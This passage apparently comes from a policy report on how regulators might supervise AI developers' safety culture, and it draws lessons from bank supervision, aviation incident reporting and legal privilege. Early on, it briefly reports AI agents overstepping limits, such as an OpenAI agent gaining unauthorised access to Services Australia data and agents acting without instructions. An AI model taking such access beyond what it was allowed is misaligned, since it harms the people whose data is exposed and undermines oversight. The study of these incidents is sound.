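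In November, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* still described the Force as "a group of advisers" and its reporting standards as work in progress. The Force's early December meeting with AI companies mainly set dates for the White House accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and wanted an oversight committee to meet by 31 January.

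The Force can still draw on its members' agencies. Ferguson helps lead it, so the FTC might investigate a developer that ignored the Force's reporting demand, but it would have to identify a possible violation of a law it enforces. The Justice Department has also set up a task force to coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors can use a grand jury to summon almost any witness, but only to investigate a possible crime. Federal hacking offences generally require intent, which is hard to prove against a developer whose agent acted without instructions.

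Congress had not filled the gap by early December. The main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of its two sponsors was rewriting it, and Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without her co-sponsor.

### Inquiries that start too late

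Officials can't issue a subpoena about an incident they have never heard of. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the 2026 incidents only through independent researchers and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

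Australia had the same problem. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia (the agency that runs Medicare) and three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until mid-September. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents, and Parliament can imprison or fine people who refuse. A committee examining the Medicare breach could use those powers to help establish why OpenAI waited, but only after the delay had happened.

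The Australian government has decided that it needs more than its existing powers. It accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and plans to create an AI safety regulator. The duties it is considering for developers include promptly reporting incidents and having their models independently assessed. The published summary does not mention interviews with staff.

An investigation also covers only one period. By the time FTC staff have read a developer's documents about one launch, the tester's team may have worked on two more models. The process takes time partly because lawyers manage it. A company can negotiate the scope of a demand, ask the FTC to withdraw it and then contest it in court, where constitutional limits may also apply. A witness can bring a lawyer too. A resident bank examiner can ask routine questions without most of this legal process.

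### Repeated orders as a form of supervision

Section 6(b) expressly allows the FTC to require annual reports, and the agency has long done so. It regularly orders the largest cigarette manufacturers to report their sales and advertising spending, and has published reports on the industry since 1967. A federal agency normally needs approval from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more companies. There are only about five frontier labs, so the FTC could question all of them every year without that approval.

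Annual orders would show whether the number of delayed launches was rising or falling, and the FTC could follow up on evasive answers. This would improve on anything federal officials now receive. But companies can learn to game periodic reports, and the FTC would have no general right to visit their offices between reports or to delay a launch because of a worrying answer.

The FTC can get closer to supervision through a settlement. Its orders against companies accused of breaking consumer protection law often last 20 years and let its staff demand further reports, take depositions and interview employees who agree to talk. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement also required a new board committee and regular outside assessments. A similar order could require an AI developer to record every objection to a launch. But the FTC would first need a violation serious enough to make the developer settle,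 so it would watch developers without one less closely.

Repeated orders under section 705 of the Defense Production Act could provide most of what a supervisor needs to see, because the section covers premises and sworn testimony as well as reports. As long as the Act remained in force, a president could revive the quarterly reporting scheme and add regular interviews without a new AI law. A court might doubt that permanent monitoring of a company's culture was necessary to administer a defence law, especially since the Supreme Court has become more sceptical of agencies that find major new powers in old statutes. Section 705 also provides only information, so an official who learned from a sworn interview that the tester wanted two more weeks would need some other power to make the company wait.

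## Can a culture be judged without interviews and observation?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act might let an American official question the tester under oath, and a right like Germany's would let an official watch a board discuss the next launch. Both powers are intrusive, so a legislature that already gives its regulator documents and access to models needs to know how much more the regulator would learn from them. Bank supervisors have tried several ways of judging a bank's culture and have published enough to compare what each one adds.

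### How Dutch supervisors examine a board

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, began examining behaviour and culture after concluding from the 2008 financial crisis that figures alone were not enough. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 handbook for supervisors elsewhere, reports 52 assessments since 2010, but its table lists 54: 20 at banks, 17 at insurers, 11 at pension funds and 6 at trust offices.

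The examination team starts by reading background documents, such as organisation charts, codes of conduct and staff satisfaction surveys, to decide what to look into. At one large institution, for example, supervisors couldn't tell whether the management board or the supervisory board was really in charge. The team then picks one important decision, such as a merger or a new product, and studies how the board reached it. Questions about a particular decision require people to say what they did, instead of answering in generalities as they can when asked about culture in general.

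The team reads the minutes and papers on that decision and asks each board member to complete a written self-assessment. Some directors have instead sent a CV or a letter saying they did not understand the questions, but DNB generally insists on the self-assessment.

Interviews with directors and staff are the core of the method. The interviewers prepare a list of themes but follow up on whatever the person says. They can see when a question makes someone uncomfortable, and the person has to answer without help, whereas a company's lawyers can help write the answers when the AI Office sends written questions. At one firm, directors kept using the word "respect", which would have looked harmless in a set of minutes. The interviewers asked every director what it meant and concluded that the board members were still too polite to criticise one another plainly, which DNB treated as a risk.

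DNB can also survey employees at all levels. Late in the examination, two supervisors often sit in on a board meeting. They watch who speaks, for how long, whom the chair calls on and how the others react, and pay little attention to the topic.

Each interviewer then sorts the findings alone before the group discusses them. The team accepts a pattern only if several methods support it. Supervisors from outside the team, some of them from the Dutch financial markets regulator, challenge the findings before and after the team settles on a rating of red, orange or green. A red rating calls for quick, formal action. In some cases, DNB's work has led to board members being dismissed.

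More than half of the boards that DNB had assessed by 2015 had serious problems. Some had a dominant chief executive whom nobody challenged, and others made their real decisions outside the formal structures. A supervisor who reads only the minutes of such a board can be misled even if the minutes are accurate.

DNB has since examined 19 banks in the euro area, nine of them outside the Netherlands. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) describes a bank where risk management was high on the agenda, but senior managers paid attention only to commercial successes. When staff turned down business because it was too risky, nobody at the top remarked on it, and employees inferred what mattered. An AI developer whose leaders celebrated every launch but never a delay could send the same message, whatever its safety framework required.

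### A bank examined from the boardroom down

DNB keeps its reports on individual firms confidential, so outsiders cannot check the evidence behind a particular judgement. An Australian inquiry can be examined more closely. In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, announced an inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the largest of them. The bank had been through a series of scandals, and the government's financial intelligence agency was suing it over breaches of money-laundering rules.

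APRA appointed a three-person panel to find out which features of the bank's organisation and culture had contributed to the scandals, and whether its planned reforms would be enough. The panel had about six months and was not to rule on customers' individual cases or on matters before the courts.

For the *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018), Laker, Broadbent and Samuel worked with a team of APRA staff and consultants to review more than 10,000 documents and conduct over 90 interviews with current and former directors and senior staff. They also sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 employees, received about 6,000 replies, and held 11 focus groups with about 110 randomly chosen managers.

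The panel found widespread complacency. Years of high profits had made the bank slow to notice risks that did not immediately cost it money, such as breaches of the law and bad treatment of customers. Staff got on well and trusted one another, which made them reluctant to criticise. The panel contrasted the bank's "chronic ease" with the "chronic unease" that industries such as nuclear power and aviation try to maintain.

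#### What the documents would have missed

Much of this was recorded in documents. Audit reports showed problems that had gone unresolved for years, some since 2010. Pay records showed how seldom executives lost part of their bonus for managing risk badly. Missing documents were also useful evidence. The panel asked for detailed plans and budgets for the bank's reform projects, in many cases did not receive them, and criticised the bank's lack of project discipline.

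The documents gave less insight into why people put up with the problems. In interviews, executives attributed poor results to changing public expectations, new regulation and unfair press coverage. Managers in the focus groups said the bank was big and complicated. In the survey, staff described a box-ticking approach to risk and a feeling of helplessness about unresolved issues. Many employees seem to have seen what was wrong and stopped expecting anyone to fix it. Someone who had read only the documents might have blamed a small compliance budget and recommended a larger one.

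The finding about politeness also depended on talking to people, because minutes that record a committee's consensus rarely show whether its members agreed or just didn't want to argue.

The panel never tried to reach its conclusions from documents alone, so nobody can be certain which ones it would have missed. In response to its findings, APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018).

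### Asking thousands of employees

A survey can reach far more employees than interviewers could meet. APRA has since developed one for the whole financial industry. It first sent about 40 questions to some 11,600 people, and 62% replied on average (ifa, *APRA to release results of pilot risk culture survey*). "Decision-making and challenge" was among the three lowest-scoring areas. By November 2022, APRA had sent surveys to more than 230,000 employees at 61 banks, insurers and pension funds (APRA, 2022). APRA's chair said that only a few supervisors in the world collect such data directly (InvestorDaily, *APRA chair lays out challenge for larger institutions risk management*).

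Putting the same questions to many firms makes the answers easier to interpret. If 70% of a bank's staff say they can challenge a decision, the supervisor needs to know that the usual figure is 90% to see that this is low. A company that runs its own survey can't make this comparison, and neither can a regulator that only asks for the results.

The quality of the answers varies, though. APRA includes a question to check whether respondents are paying attention. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* reports that 20% of respondents to the pilot survey failed it and that APRA discarded their answers. That left usable replies from only about half of the employees who received the survey. In a later survey of 18 banks, only 6% of respondents at the major banks and 7% at the others failed the question. However, only 42% of staff at the major banks replied, compared with 59% at the others, according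 to APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture*.

APRA considers these response rates fairly high. But Guerdon Associates' *APRA shares insights from its new risk culture survey* notes that taking part in the pilot was voluntary. People who fear being identified have a good reason not to reply, so a survey about speaking up could easily miss the staff who are afraid to do so.

Surveys would also be less precise at an AI developer. The Commonwealth Bank inquiry had 6,000 replies. If a developer's testing team has 20 members, one person's answer changes the result by five percentage points, and the team's manager may be able to guess who wrote a critical comment.

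### Watching a board at work

The European Central Bank's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (July 2024) sets out what the ECB looks for in a bank's risk culture. It covers leadership, communication and challenge, accountability, and incentives, and lists warning signs for each. A supervisor can find some of these signs in documents, such as a board with few independent members, but others, such as a fear of reporting mistakes, are much harder to see there. According to the guide, the ECB's tools include board papers and minutes, interviews, on-site inspections and occasional attendance at board meetings.

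Danièle Nouy, then the ECB's top supervisor, said in 2016 that attending a meeting shows in practice how well a board works (Reuters, *ECB supervisors to attend some bank board meetings to raise concerns*, 2016). When a member of the public asked about attendance, the ECB replied that its supervisors attend "just occasionally" and that it has no central register of the meetings they attend (AsktheEU, *ECB Attendance at Bank Board Meetings*, 2023). Without a register, it would be hard to find out whether attendance had improved the ECB's judgements.

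DNB accepts that a single observed meeting cannot support major conclusions, and finds that observation mostly reinforces what its other methods have already shown. Directors may also behave differently with a supervisor in the room. The chief executive of Aegon, a Dutch insurer, said that his board's meeting felt normal within minutes. He may have been right, but a chief executive is not well placed to notice when a colleague is holding back.

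The ECB never finalised its guide. The consultation drew more than 1,000 comments, and the ECB will now publish only examples of good practice (Elderson, 2026, *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*), which it expects to do in early 2027 (ECB, 2026). Elderson, who helps lead the ECB's supervision, says supervisors should not react merely because a bank departs from a supervisory guide. A bank can therefore reject the ECB's idea of a good culture, as long as its own arrangements are sound.

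### How far to trust the results

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the regulators who use the methods. DNB cites an evaluation by an outside consultancy, which found that directors of nine financial firms, experts and officials thought well of DNB's work. It also points out that firms often accept its findings. But a board may accept a finding about itself that is plausible but wrong.

A better test would be whether the firms DNB rated red later got into more trouble than those it rated green. Outsiders can't run this test without the ratings. Even DNB would struggle to interpret the result, because it makes the red firms change. If they did well afterwards, the rating might have been wrong, or the intervention might have worked.

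The Australian panel's conclusions have a different weakness. The panel knew from the start that the bank had repeatedly failed, so it was looking for an explanation. Executives at a bank without scandals might also have complained about the press and praised their own prudence, without being called complacent.

Regulators also disagree about whether such weaknesses predict trouble. Elderson calls bad governance "often the earliest and most reliable warning sign" that a bank is in difficulty. The American agencies behind the new rule on bank examinations doubt that weak policies and procedures are such a sign.

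The case for combining methods is stronger than the case for any one of them. DNB cites organisational research which found that several methods together give a more accurate picture of sensitive subjects. This makes sense because the methods tend to go wrong in different ways. An interviewer may misread a nervous director, but that mistake won't affect an anonymous survey. Relying on what a company says about itself seems especially risky. About half of the banks in DNB's later work were optimistic about their own risk culture, and those banks had even more trouble with critical discussion than the others.

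An AI supervisor would need to extend the Dutch method to staff below senior management before using it. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *De Nederlandsche Bank* observed that DNB concentrates on boards and senior managers and spends less time on how a culture develops lower down, though DNB has sometimes looked further into an organisation since then. At an AI developer, a supervisor who interviewed only directors and senior managers could miss the people who tested a model before its launch.

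### The case for relying on records

People who build AI models do much of their work in chat channels, shared documents and code repositories, all of which can record who wrote what and when, so their employers probably have unusually full archives. An official with access to one could count how often testers asked for more time before the last 20 launches, and how often they got it. She could also check whether people who objected later lost responsibilities.

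Such records have advantages over interviews. People wrote them before they knew how the launch would turn out, whereas a witness remembers it knowing what happened next. An archive also covers everyone who wrote something down, not only the people an interviewer had time to see. The records might even show some of the behaviour in the ECB's list of warning signs. For example, if managers soften the risk department's reports before the board sees them, comparing the drafts would reveal it. The Commonwealth Bank inquiry itself used emails, data on executive meetings and the chief executive's weekly messages to staff.

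Records are most useful for showing that a company ignored a warning. If a tester asked in writing for two more weeks and her manager replied that the release date was fixed, an official hardly needs an interview to see the problem. Showing that a culture is healthy is much harder, because a lack of objections in the records, like a lack of whistleblowers, could mean either that staff had no concerns or that they didn't raise them.

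Staff may also write less once they know that a regulator reads their messages. American regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion since 2021 because employees discussed business on private messaging apps that the firms did not archive. An AI developer's engineers could likewise agree to talk by phone.

METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI is a useful test because few inquiries have had such a rich digital record. Even so, the investigators learned from OpenAI's researchers that the unauthorised message boards had started before the period under review. A search of staff messages might have revealed this, but the investigators would have needed a reason to look that far back.

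### Consent with the law in reserve

Little of the evidence from banking came from formal orders. Laker and colleagues say they requested their 10,000 documents and the bank "voluntarily produced" them. The bank also arranged the interviews and helped with the survey and focus groups. The legal undertaking it later gave the regulator, published by APRA (2018), records its cooperation. Firms must undergo DNB's examinations, but the supervisors ask to attend board meetings and rely on trust to get people to talk. Employees did not have to answer APRA's pilot survey.

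The Commonwealth Bank was dealing with a regulator that could legally demand information and make the bank hold more capital, as it then did. Refusing to cooperate would have had serious consequences for the bank, whereas an AI developer can usually decline a request for interviews with much milder ones. The bank's example is therefore weak support for the argument, which an AI developer might make, that a supervisor can manage without the power to compel interviews. The experience of banks suggests that a supervisor with this power would seldom have to use it, but provides little evidence of how people answer when they are compelled.

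### The launch decision, method by method

Suppose a developer released its model on the planned date, and the tester who wanted two more weeks said so only to a colleague over lunch. An official follows the Dutch method and chooses this launch as the decision to study.

She begins with the documents. According to the minutes, the meeting approved the release in nine minutes and nobody objected. The test report is complete, and the logs show that the last test finished the evening before. The process looks rushed, but it breaks no rule. She can obtain these internal records only if her power to demand them is not limited to proving a breach.

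Next, the official asks each manager separately to write down who could have stopped the launch. The head of research names the chief executive, while the head of safety names herself. Their disagreement suggests that the company never settled the question. The official needs a power to put questions to individuals, because the company would send back a single agreed answer.

The official then surveys the 20 members of the testing team, and 14 reply. Five of the 14 disagree that they could ask for a delay without harming their careers. The result is worrying, but she doesn't know why those five disagree or what the six who didn't reply think. To run the survey, she needs the company to pass it on to its staff and let them reply directly to her. Individual testers can remain free to ignore it.

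She then interviews eight members of the team, choosing them herself so that the company can't send only its happiest employees. She asks each one about the last time someone wanted to delay a release. Three describe the same case from the year before, when an engineer delayed a launch by a week and was then left off the next project. The tester has heard the story too. When the official asks whether it affected her, she hesitates, then says she would have liked another two weeks. The colleague from the lunch confirms that the tester said so at the time.

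The engineer's manager may have had a good reason for leaving him off the project, so the official has to interview the manager as well. Even if the reason was good, the testers believed that the engineer lost his place because of the delay, and that belief was enough to keep one of them quiet. To conduct these interviews, the official needs the power to question named employees even when there is no suspected breach.

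Finally, the official attends the meeting on the next launch and sees the chair ask for objections while closing his laptop. This requires a right to attend the meeting where the company decides on a release. A right to attend board meetings might not be enough, since a developer may leave launch decisions to a committee of managers.

| Method | What it adds in this case | Power needed | Does the AI Office have it for model providers? |
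|---|---|---|---|
| Records | A quick approval with no recorded objection | To demand internal records without suspecting a breach | Yes, where necessary to assess compliance |
| Separate written answers | Managers disagree about who could stop the launch | To question individuals in writing | No; the company answers |
| Staff survey | Some testers fear for their careers | To make the company distribute a survey | Probably not |
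| Interviews | The earlier delay, and why the tester kept quiet | To question employees whom the official chooses | No |
| Observation | How the chair treats objections | To attend the meeting that decides on a launch | No |

In this example, the interviews contribute much more than the observation, which mainly confirms what the testers have said. That fits DNB's experience. The records are still essential, because without the minutes and logs the official would not have known what to ask. If the tester had put her doubts in an email, the records might even have been enough. She had not, so an official with only the records would have found a hurried meeting and no sign that anyone had wanted to wait.

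## Do compulsory powers produce candid answers?

In the launch example, the tester hesitated before telling the official that she would have liked another two weeks. The official wasn't accusing her company of anything, but could have required her to answer. People disagree about which of those facts matters more for candour.

One view is that people speak frankly only when they are not under investigation. On this view, a formal notice brings in lawyers, who tell the tester to answer only the question asked, and the conversation becomes the first stage of a legal defence. A US appeals court used a similar argument in 1992 to explain why the law keeps discussions between banks and examiners confidential. It reasoned that bank supervision is informal and continuous, so it depends on both sides being open.

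The rival view is that companies are open because refusal is not an option, as the Commonwealth Bank's cooperation with APRA may illustrate.

American bank supervision offers a partial test. Examiners there have full legal access, and several reviews have examined what they did with it.

### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, asked the Columbia finance professor David Beim to examine its failings before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* put much of the blame on a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their bosses and waited for a consensus. One employee told him it took only three weeks in the job to see the "capture" set in. The staff were speaking to an outsider who had no power over them and quoted them anonymously.

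Beim wanted the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up. It later hired Carmen Segarra, a compliance lawyer, and placed her at Goldman Sachs. According to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio at work between November 2011 and May 2012.

Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman helped Santander, a Spanish bank, to meet a capital requirement. This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* reports that the New York Fed's senior official at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". The examiners questioned Goldman about it. Afterwards, one of them worried that seeming too critical might discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future, which gave the examiners a reason not to act on what Goldman told them.

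Segarra also recalled a Goldman employee saying that some consumer laws did not apply to clients who were wealthy enough. When she expressed surprise, a colleague told her that she hadn't heard it.

The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. According to ProPublica, she sued, claiming that it had retaliated against her for refusing to drop a negative finding about Goldman, but a judge threw out the case without ruling on the merits. In a statement quoted by PBS, the New York Fed said it had dismissed her purely for poor performance. The recordings come from one examiner and journalists chose the excerpts, so they can't establish how the whole institution worked, but they fit what Beim heard in his interviews.

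In both accounts, supervisors' main failure was in how they used what they knew. Beim also found that their understanding had failed because they relied too much on banks to control their own risks.

### Wells Fargo

From 2002 to 2016, Wells Fargo's sales targets led employees to open millions of accounts and other products without customers' permission. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) shows that in January 2010 OCC examiners questioned Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming the bonus scheme. She replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners looked for the root cause.

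Her explanation had some support. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), found that companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. The examiners couldn't tell from the number of complaints alone whether the bank was unusually honest or unusually troubled. They could have found out by reading a sample of the complaints and talking to the people who made them.

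The examiners missed other chances. Their plan for 2011 included a 66-day examination of pay below executive level and suggested a companywide survey, but managers replaced it with a 20-day look at the bank's own audit of pay. In 2013 they received a PowerPoint presentation on the bonus scheme and gave it only a "high-level" review. They told the bank in January 2014 that they had found nothing in the scheme to encourage aggressive selling. By then the Los Angeles Times had published two articles on the subject.

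The OCC also received 14 whistleblower cases about sales practices between 2012 and 2016, but its main filing system had no documentation for eight of them. The Treasury's inspector general suggests in American Banker's *‘Solid reputation’* that a proper process for reviewing such complaints could have exposed the problem sooner.

Tolstedt later concealed information from the OCC by helping to prepare a May 2015 memo for its examiners that left out how many employees had been dismissed for sales misconduct or had resigned while under investigation for it. According to the Justice Department's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination*, she also hid how little of the suspicious activity the bank investigated. In 2014 it had investigated at most 0.05% of the employees whose activity raised a red flag.

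A former Wells Fargo executive pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation instead of prison, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Wells Fargo Executive Avoids Prison Over Accounts Scandal* (2023) reports. The OCC separately imposed a $17 million penalty and banned her from banking.

The threat of prison didn't make Tolstedt candid. But since at least early 2010, the examiners had received internal reports showing that sales violations were the leading category of ethics complaints and dismissals, so they could see the problem five years before the misleading memo. They first failed to understand it, because they accepted management's account, and then failed to act on the warnings they had recorded. They seem to have questioned mostly managers, so the case doesn't show whether branch employees would have told them the truth.

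### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review. Lack of candour was not the main problem. In 2022 one of the bank's directors told supervisors that controls always lag behind growth.

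The supervisors did misunderstand some of what they saw. In May 2021 they gave the bank their top rating for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals. One of their usual measures made the bank's deposits look stable, although much of the money was in large, uninsured accounts. The bank had also broken its own interest rate risk limits on and off since 2017, but supervisors did not treat that risk as material until late 2022.

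Once they recognised more of the weaknesses, they acted too slowly. They spent over seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to manage risk better, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

The reason for the delay is still in dispute. In interviews for the 2023 review, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. The review said no formal policy required this, as quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. The interviews therefore provided evidence of an unwritten expectation that documents would probably have missed. But this account was also convenient for the staff, who had failed to stop a bank collapse. The Federal Reserve's inspector general did not identify a less assertive culture as a root cause, according to Davis Polk (2023).

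Starling, a consulting firm, reached a third conclusion in a review for the Federal Reserve in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports Starling's preliminary findings that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, but that some thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. Starling blamed a long-standing culture of risk aversion rather than the deregulation of 2018. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had earlier questioned the firm's connections to a former head of supervision, said the review rewrote history.

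None of these explanations depends on the bank having kept examiners out. The Federal Reserve now asks examination teams for monthly reports so that examiners can raise concerns with senior supervisors without fear of reprisal, according to Yeni Safak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse*. An AI supervisor would need something similar, because officials who are afraid to contradict their own managers are poorly placed to help testers who have the same fear.

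### Protecting the person who answers

The three cases show that access doesn't guarantee good supervision, but they reveal little about how to get candid answers from nervous employees. Air accident investigators have more experience with that problem, because a pilot who gives an honest account may be admitting fault.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. Under the annex, countries must not release witness statements for other purposes unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to investigations. EU Regulation 996/2010 combines this protection with compulsory powers. Investigators can summon witnesses and require them to produce evidence, but generally no one else can obtain the witnesses' statements.

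British judges applied such rules after a display aircraft crashed at Shoreham in 2015, killing 11 people. The police wanted the statements the pilot had given to accident investigators. In 2016 the High Court refused, partly because disclosure would deter people from answering investigators candidly in future, but it allowed the police to have film from the cockpit. A rule can therefore protect what someone tells investigators and still let the police use other evidence against that person.

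A limit on using interviewees' statements to prosecute them would help the manager who approved a risky launch more than the tester who doubted it. The tester has probably committed no offence, so this protection is worth little to her. She is more likely to fear her employer, which is why it matters who else attends the interview.

The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, interviews subpoenaed witnesses separately and lets each bring a lawyer of her choice. Its rules allow it to exclude a lawyer who also represents others, such as the employer, only if it has concrete evidence that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the inquiry. The first version of these rules set a lower threshold, but a court rejected it in 1991. An AI law could instead give the tester access to an independent lawyer whom the company pays but does not choose, and who has no duty to tell the company what the tester said.

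An official can also make it harder to identify a source by interviewing most of a team, whether or not each person has anything to report. An anonymous survey that the official runs herself protects people further. Research on surveys generally finds that people admit more on a form they complete alone than to an interviewer.

A ban on retaliation is essential but slow to enforce. In 2017 the US labour department ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager who had lost his job after reporting suspected fraud in 2010, and to pay him about $5.4 million. The order came roughly seven years after he left, and until then his colleagues could not tell whether the law would protect him.

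### Whether protection raises reporting

Under a 2001 change to Danish law, air traffic controllers and others in aviation had to report safety incidents, but the authorities promised confidentiality and would not normally punish people for what they reported. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the first year after it.

Protection probably doesn't account for all of that increase, because the law also created a duty to report and came with a campaign to persuade controllers to use the new system. But without protection, the duty would have required controllers to incriminate themselves, and many would presumably have stayed silent about incidents nobody else had noticed.

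In the United States, pilots can report incidents to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting within ten days, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. Michal Tamuz, in *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987), found that pilots reported more after the aviation regulator began using computers to detect errors. Pilots who expected the regulator to catch them had more reason to seek protection. This supports the view that an enforcement power can encourage candour if people can protect themselves by being open.

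These studies count reports of events. A controller knows when two aircraft have come too close, but a tester may be unsure whether her unease about a model is worth reporting. More reports also don't prove that each one is more honest. There seems to be no good study comparing what employees tell a supervisor in compelled and voluntary interviews, in banking or elsewhere.

### Confidentiality agreements and equity at AI developers

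AI developers' staff may have unusually strong reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released most former employees from the promise.

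Compulsion can make it easier for someone bound by such an agreement to talk. If an official only invites her to an interview, she has to work out whether her contract allows her to accept, perhaps by asking the company's lawyers. A contract generally can't excuse her from answering a lawful demand.

A ban on retaliation would need to cover an employee's shares as well as her job. Staff at a private company can often sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so the company could punish her by excluding her from the sale. But a ban could not protect her if the shares fell in value. If she holds $2 million of equity and thinks her answer might delay an important model, she has a financial reason to play down her doubts, even in a private interview with her own lawyer present. This incentive is usually weaker for pilots, who rarely have that much invested in their airline.

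An official can partly allow for this by using the Dutch method of asking about one decision and checking the answers against other evidence. Former employees who have sold their shares have less to lose by answering candidly, although some will have grievances.

The evidence from aviation supports giving an AI supervisor the power to compel interviews, with strict limits on using the answers to punish interviewees or their employer. The limits shouldn't stop the supervisor from acting on a danger, or she could repeat the failure of Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who knew about the bank's problems but acted too late. If the tester said that the model's safeguards were weak, the supervisor could treat this as a lead, have experts test the model, and base any order to delay the launch on the test results.

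## Legal limits on compelled evidence: privilege, silence, secrecy and borders

A statute that gave an official the right to question a tester at an AI company would not entitle the official to every answer. The company could withhold what the tester had told its lawyers, and a manager who feared prosecution might refuse to speak. An American court could consider whether the Constitution allowed the official to enter the company's building. If the official worked in Brussels and the tester in San Francisco, the official might have no way to make the tester attend an interview.

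### Legal privilege

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, even from a regulator with a general power to demand documents. This matters for AI developers because their lawyers may read draft risk assessments or join launch discussions.

In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals & Akcros Chemicals v Commission & Ors* (2010), the leading EU case on in-house lawyers, the European Court of Justice held that privilege applies only if the exchange relates to the client's rights of defence and the client does not employ the lawyer. It reasoned that an employee can't ignore his employer's commercial strategy. The case concerned two emails that Commission inspectors copied at a chemicals company in Manchester in 2003, exchanged between the general manager and a lawyer employed by the parent company. The court refused to protect them even though the lawyer belonged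 to the Dutch bar and his contract promised him professional independence.

An earlier case, AM & S (1982), also requires the lawyer to have the right to practise in an EU country. Read literally, that excludes an outside lawyer qualified only in California. Both are competition cases, and the procedural rules the European Commission adopted for model providers in July 2026 don't mention privilege. The EU courts would probably apply similar principles to the AI Act, since they treat privilege as part of the right to a defence. They might be more generous, because in a 2024 tax case from Luxembourg the Court of Justice gave strong protection to an outside lawyer's advice in any field of law.

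American law protects in-house lawyers' communications too. In Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981), the Supreme Court extended the privilege to what employees below senior management tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts. The company could keep secret what the tester told its lawyer about the launch, but she would still have to tell an official, if asked, that she had wanted two more weeks.

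#### How bank supervisors get privileged papers

American bank regulators claim a right to read privileged documents. *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, by Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms, quotes a senior lawyer at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency who called examiners' authority to review a bank's records "plenary". According to JD Supra's *What’s Privilege Got to Do with It*, examiners can also interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full.

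The seven firms, which wrote their memo with a bank association, dispute this. They argue that only an express statute can override privilege, and they found no court ruling in the regulators' favour. The Federal Reserve accepted in 1997 that the courts would have to decide. Banks seldom test this in court, because refusing a regulator's demand could damage their relationship with the supervisor.

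Banks can also hand over privileged papers more safely than other companies. A company that shows a privileged document to one government agency usually loses the privilege against everyone. K&L Gates cites a 2012 ruling to this effect by the federal appeals court that covers California. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes a case in which MIT gave privileged papers to a Defense Department auditor and later argued that it had no choice. The court rejected that argument because MIT had chosen to become a defence contractor.

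Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code, a bank that gives information to a federal, state or foreign banking authority during supervision keeps any privilege it has against anyone else. If the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reads a lawyer's report on a new loan, customers who sue the bank can't use that disclosure to obtain the report.

The clause protects only information given to the authorities it names. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, legislators proposed a bill to add the bureau to the clause (summarised by LegiList), and the clause now includes it. A court would be unlikely to treat an AI supervisor as a banking authority, so an AI law would need its own clause.

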